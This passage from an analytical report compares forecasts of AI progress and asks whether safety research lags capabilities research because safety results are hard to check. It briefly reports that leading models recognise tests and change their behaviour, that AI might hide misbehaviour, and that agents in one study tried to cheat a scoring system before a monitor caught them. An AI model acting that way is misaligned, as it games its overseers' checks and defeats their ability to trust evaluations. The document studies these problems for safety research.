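Few of these people have made dated forecasts for every domain, so much of this table is inferred from their arguments:

| | Gradual (Narayanan and Kapoor) | Separate speeds (Wei) | Sudden elsewhere (Paleka) | Fast (Chan and colleagues, Forethought) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI writes the code, users gain moderately | Fast where tests are good | Steady gains | Gains that keep accelerating |
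| Laboratory science | Slow change in how laboratories work | Fast for quick assays, slow for trials | Little at first, then abrupt gains | Slow until AI research is automated, then fast |
| Robotics | Adoption over decades | Slower than software | Late, then abrupt | Late, then robots build robots |
| Economic output | Close to past growth for many years | No sharp break | No break until companies turn to other jobs | Little at first, then far above past growth |

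Economic evidence so far mostly fits the gradual view. Fewer than a quarter of American businesses told the Census Bureau that they used AI in early 2026, and faster coding has brought few visible benefits to users. Progress in mathematics is harder to reconcile with the gradual view's expectation that better AI will depend on feedback from real use. Models went from failing most of FrontierMath's hardest problems to solving nearly all of them in little more than a year.

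Wei's view conflicts least with the evidence, but mainly because it is compatible with almost any set of speeds. It would be hard to defend if a wide range of tasks, including ones that are hard to check, began to accelerate in the same few months.

Paleka's view has more problems. AI progress in mathematics sped up sharply before anyone had automated AI research, which he would not have expected if AI research were the companies' only priority. METR also found that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, so AI research hasn't been very steady lately. His defenders could answer that skill at mathematics is a by-product of training AI to do research, and that a doubling is mild compared with the change coming to teachers' jobs. His main prediction, that other jobs will change suddenly, can't be tested until the companies have automated their own.

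The most specific prediction from the fast view is about AI research. Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations in which, by mid-2028, AI can do research projects that take people months. The prediction depends heavily on which trend continues. In two years, a time horizon that doubles every three months grows 256-fold, while one that doubles every seven months, as it did before 2024, grows only about 11-fold. The usual time horizon is also measured at a 50% success rate, so a company that relied on AI for such projects would have to cope with many failures.

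Automating most coding hasn't led to anything like an explosion in useful software, which counts against the fast view today. Its supporters can reply that this is because people are still involved in the work, and that the explosion will start when they no longer are. There is hardly any evidence yet for or against the physical half of the view. Early evidence could come from sales of industrial robots. If they doubled every year from the 542,000 that companies installed in 2024, they would pass 17 million in 2029.

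## Does safety research fall behind because its results are hard to check?

AI companies do two kinds of research that compete for the same staff and chips. Capabilities research makes AI systems able to do more, and safety research tries to stop them from causing harm. A company can score a new model's programming skills within hours, but it can't easily score how the model will behave in situations nobody has tested. If AI mostly speeds up work that a program can score, capabilities research may advance faster than safety research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* raises this possibility and adds that AI systems might hide their misbehaviour, which would make it hard to tell whether safety was improving.

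Safety research could fall behind capabilities research even if AI speeds up both. Suppose AI makes work whose results are easy to check ten times as fast and leaves everything else unchanged. If 80 percent of capabilities work and 50 percent of safety work is easy to check, capabilities research goes about 3.6 times as fast and safety research about 1.8 times. To keep the two moving at the same pace, a company would have to double safety's resources relative to capabilities, and that would work only if extra people could speed up the work that is hard to check. The 80 and 50 percent shares are invented, because nobody has measured the real ones.

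### Christiano on what gets measured

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made an early version of this argument in *What failure looks like*, published in March 2019. He compares persuading a voter, Bob, to vote for Alice with helping Bob figure out whether Alice would bring about the society he wants. Someone trying to persuade Bob can test many approaches and keep the ones that work. Trial and error doesn't work for helping him decide, because no quick result shows whether the help was any good. Christiano draws a similar contrast between reducing reported crime and actually preventing crime.

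People already find measurable goals easier to pursue than goals that are hard to measure. Christiano expected machine learning to widen this gap, because it can search a huge number of strategies for one that scores well. He was writing about society as a whole, but the gap also applies to safety research, where it is much easier to measure a drop in the failures a test detects than to measure whether a system has become safe.

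The argument is weaker if skills learned on measurable tasks carry over to other tasks, as they partly did in Yin and colleagues' experiments with mathematics and conversation. In a comment under the essay, Christiano also wrote that his median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid a catastrophe.

### Four kinds of safety research

How hard safety research is to check depends on the kind of research. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. (Alignment means getting AI to behave as people intend.) Some research tries to improve a number. Normal science relies on experiments, and people can test an interpretation of one experiment by running another. In what he calls conceptual research, people can only think and argue about whether a claim is right. Carlsmith thinks humans have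 a fairly strong record of judging normal science but a pretty weak one of judging conceptual research.

Applied to safety, this gives roughly four kinds of work, with normal science covering the middle two:

| Work | Example | How people can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing a known failure | Stopping a model from agreeing with users' mistakes | Benchmark scores before and after |
| Finding unknown failures | Looking for harmful behaviour that no benchmark covers | Reproducing a reported failure |
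| Interpreting a model's internals | Finding what makes a model refuse a request | Changing that part and seeing whether behaviour changes as predicted |
| Judging arguments about future systems | Deciding whether a method will still work on AI far more capable than people | Argument among experts |

Researchers can usually confirm a reported failure, but it is much harder to confirm that no failures remain. If a model passes 10,000 random tests, its true failure rate could still be about 0.03 percent (the upper end of a 95 percent confidence interval). At 100 million requests a day, that would mean 30,000 daily failures. This calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model behaves the same in both. According to *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, however, leading models increasingly recognize tests and adjust their behaviour.

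Explanations of a model's internals are similarly hard to check. If changing one part of a model stops it from refusing requests, that part matters to refusal, but other parts may matter too. Researchers can make both kinds of work easier to score by planting a known answer. One team trains a hidden objective into a model, and another team tries to find it. But a planted objective may be easier to find than one that arose by accident.

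Arguments about future systems are the hardest to check, partly because they combine many pieces of evidence. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute warn that AI-run safety research could produce a convincing but wrong assessment of the next model, even if no AI system is trying to deceive anyone. One of their main concerns is that pieces of evidence may share a hidden mistake.

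Suppose a model has a 50 percent chance of being unsafe and goes through ten tests. A safe model always passes, while an unsafe one passes each test half the time. If the tests are independent and the model passes all ten, the chance that it is unsafe falls to about 0.1 percent. Now suppose there is a 10 percent chance that all ten tests rest on the same false assumption, in which case an unsafe model would pass every one. The chance that a model that passes all ten is unsafe is then about 9 percent. Automated researchers could add a hundred more tests, but if those rested on the same assumption, the figure would hardly change.

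### Ten failures that automated researchers reduced

The best evidence that AI can speed up safety research comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They studied ten failures, including deception, hallucination, privacy violations and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief). For each failure, they chose a small open model with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters and had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 look for a way to retrain it to reduce the failure.

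Four agents first surveyed the published research. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, repeating this cycle:

1. An agent read the survey and the other agents' results, then chose a method.
2. It wrote a short paper describing the method before seeing any results.
3. A monitoring model checked the code. It rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model.
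4. The agent trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
5. A separate program scored the model and posted the result for all five agents.

Each failure had three to five benchmarks. On each one, a method's score was the share of the gap to a perfect result that it closed, so an improvement from 60 to 80 percent counted as 0.5. The agents had to raise the overall score, which was the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closed 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 of the gaps would score 0.4, while an ordinary average would give it 0.57. If one benchmark didn't improve, the overall score was zero. Chen and colleagues also disqualified methods that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

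The agents found methods that reduced all ten failures. For every failure, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues selected for further testing kept working on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. They also did better than the untrained models in almost every comparison made using Petri, a tool that tries to provoke bad behaviour over several turns of conversation. The variety of benchmarks mattered, because optimizing for only one did not produce improvements that carried over.

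Monitoring caught 39 attempts by the agents to cheat among 1,601 methods. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance.

In an early test on a much stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the unfinished model scored 65 percent for alignment on Petri, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. This is impressive for about 2,400 training examples, but Sonnet 5 was optimizing for Petri scores, and the unfinished model had already received some alignment training.

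Two other recent studies report similar results. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that reduced sycophancy, political bias and one type of jailbreak (a trick that gets a model to ignore its safety training). In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that agents outperformed human researchers at training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. Anthropic staff took part in all three studies, so independent teams still need to repeat the results.

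### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 human researchers for ideas. All had at least a year's experience in technical AI safety (2.5 years on average) and had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. They supplied 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. Chen and colleagues implemented each idea and scored it the same way as the agents' methods.

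The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and took an average of 6.4 hours to get ahead. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap and the human researchers closed 20 percent. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general abilities. The agents cost about $4 an hour, and the human researchers were paid $150.

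Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest, mainly because the human researchers got only one attempt. They never saw their scores and couldn't improve their ideas, whereas the agents could revise their methods for two days. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. If 150 methods were equally good and random error had a standard deviation of 5 points, the best score would be about 13 points too high on average. That could explain a narrow win, but random error would have to be about five times as large to explain the 65-point difference on deception.

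A fairer test would give people the same chips, scores and number of attempts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the strongest safety researchers might also do better than these 28.

They ran another comparison that is more relevant to research judgment. In 30 runs, the agents started from a human idea, and in 30 others they chose their own direction. The results were similar, so the agents apparently didn't need a person to suggest a good method. But they did rely on earlier human research. For sycophancy, 98 percent of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, which builds on a technique published in 2023.

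All of this belongs in the table's first row. People had already identified the ten failures and built ways to score them, which is often the harder part. The paper was originally titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized", which describes the result more accurately. Chen and colleagues point out that agents have nothing to optimize when a failure has no benchmark. They also expect alignment to improve more slowly than capabilities if the worst failures appear only when AI works on something for days, because each attempt to fix them would take much longer than 30 minutes.

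The study is strong evidence against the claim that safety research as a whole is hard to automate. It is consistent with the narrower claim that AI speeds up any work that people can score.

### Is capabilities research any easier to check?

The forum post *AI Safety Isn't So Unique* argues that people exaggerate the difference between safety and other fields. It claims that only the final question, whether people can safely build AI far more capable than themselves, is unusually hard to check. Experts can judge whether a safety paper is technically correct or will lead to further research about as well as they can in other fields. Some medical results are also hard to check. Nobody can train an AI medical researcher directly on whether its ideas cure Alzheimer's disease, because the answer takes too long to arrive.

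Capabilities research looks easier because scores keep going up, but the post argues that it matters which scores go up, since a model can do well on a benchmark and still be less useful than its score suggests. AI companies therefore need good research judgment for capabilities too. The post predicts that they will look hard for ways to train it, with a good chance that the same methods will help safety research.

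Kirgis and colleagues' agents showed poor judgment on two questions that didn't require predicting the behaviour of future systems, which supports part of this. But METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that capabilities research can make a lot of progress without such judgment. The post's author concedes that AI trained only on narrow, checkable tasks would probably speed up capabilities somewhat more than safety, which seems a fair description of the situation in 2026.

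A wrong measurement can also have worse consequences in safety research than in capabilities research. If a company optimizes for the wrong capabilities benchmark, customers will be disappointed and the company can fix the next version. Many safety failures, such as sycophancy, also get corrected this way because users can notice them and complain. But nobody can safely release a dangerous system to find out whether it causes a catastrophe. Bowkis and colleagues contrast this with physics, where scientists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the luminiferous ether until experiments and a better theory made them give up the idea. Researchers who wrongly trust a very powerful AI system may not get the chance to correct their mistake.

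Bowkis and colleagues also expect AI's research errors to be harder to spot than human ones, because training on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. AI may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model that it is being tested. They argue this without an experiment comparing how often reviewers miss AI errors and human errors.

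Carlsmith is more hopeful because he thinks AI could first do a huge amount of empirical safety research, including experiments on how to check AI's work and interpret models. Better checking methods could then make it safer to hand over conceptual research to AI. He is also encouraged that companies want to automate biology and physics, which are hard to evaluate too. But if AI speeds up capabilities research long before it speeds up those sciences, solutions to the evaluation problem may arrive too late to help.

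The post is probably right that safety and capabilities research differ less in how easily people can check the work than is often assumed. But it is less convincing as a reason to expect safety research to keep up, because safety research has less room for error than capabilities research, which can advance on imperfect scores.

### Measuring the balance

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes 14 metrics, several of which could show whether AI helps capabilities research or safety research more. Companies could compare AI's performance on research tasks from each field, or run controlled trials of people, AI and mixed teams on both kinds of task. They could also ask safety teams and teams that train new models how much AI speeds up their work, and compare the answers.

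The staff survey would be easy to run but would have the problems of self-reported productivity. The task scores would be more objective, but existing benchmarks mostly cover software engineering, and the paper calls for more tests of safety work such as interpreting models and searching for failures. New benchmarks could still mislead if they included only the safety work that is easy to score. A benchmark of problems like Chen and colleagues' ten failures would make safety research look much closer to full automation than it is.

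Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing agents on research that people have already completed but that the AI could not have seen in training. Combined with Kirgis and colleagues' method, this could allow a direct comparison between safety and capabilities research. Agents would get, for example, 50 unpublished questions from each field, with the same time and money for each, and experts would blindly grade their papers alongside human ones. If successive models improved as quickly on the safety questions as on the capabilities questions, that would be good evidence that safety research isn't falling behind, at least for work with known answers. The test couldn't cover arguments about AI systems that don't exist yet, because nobody has the answers to grade them against.
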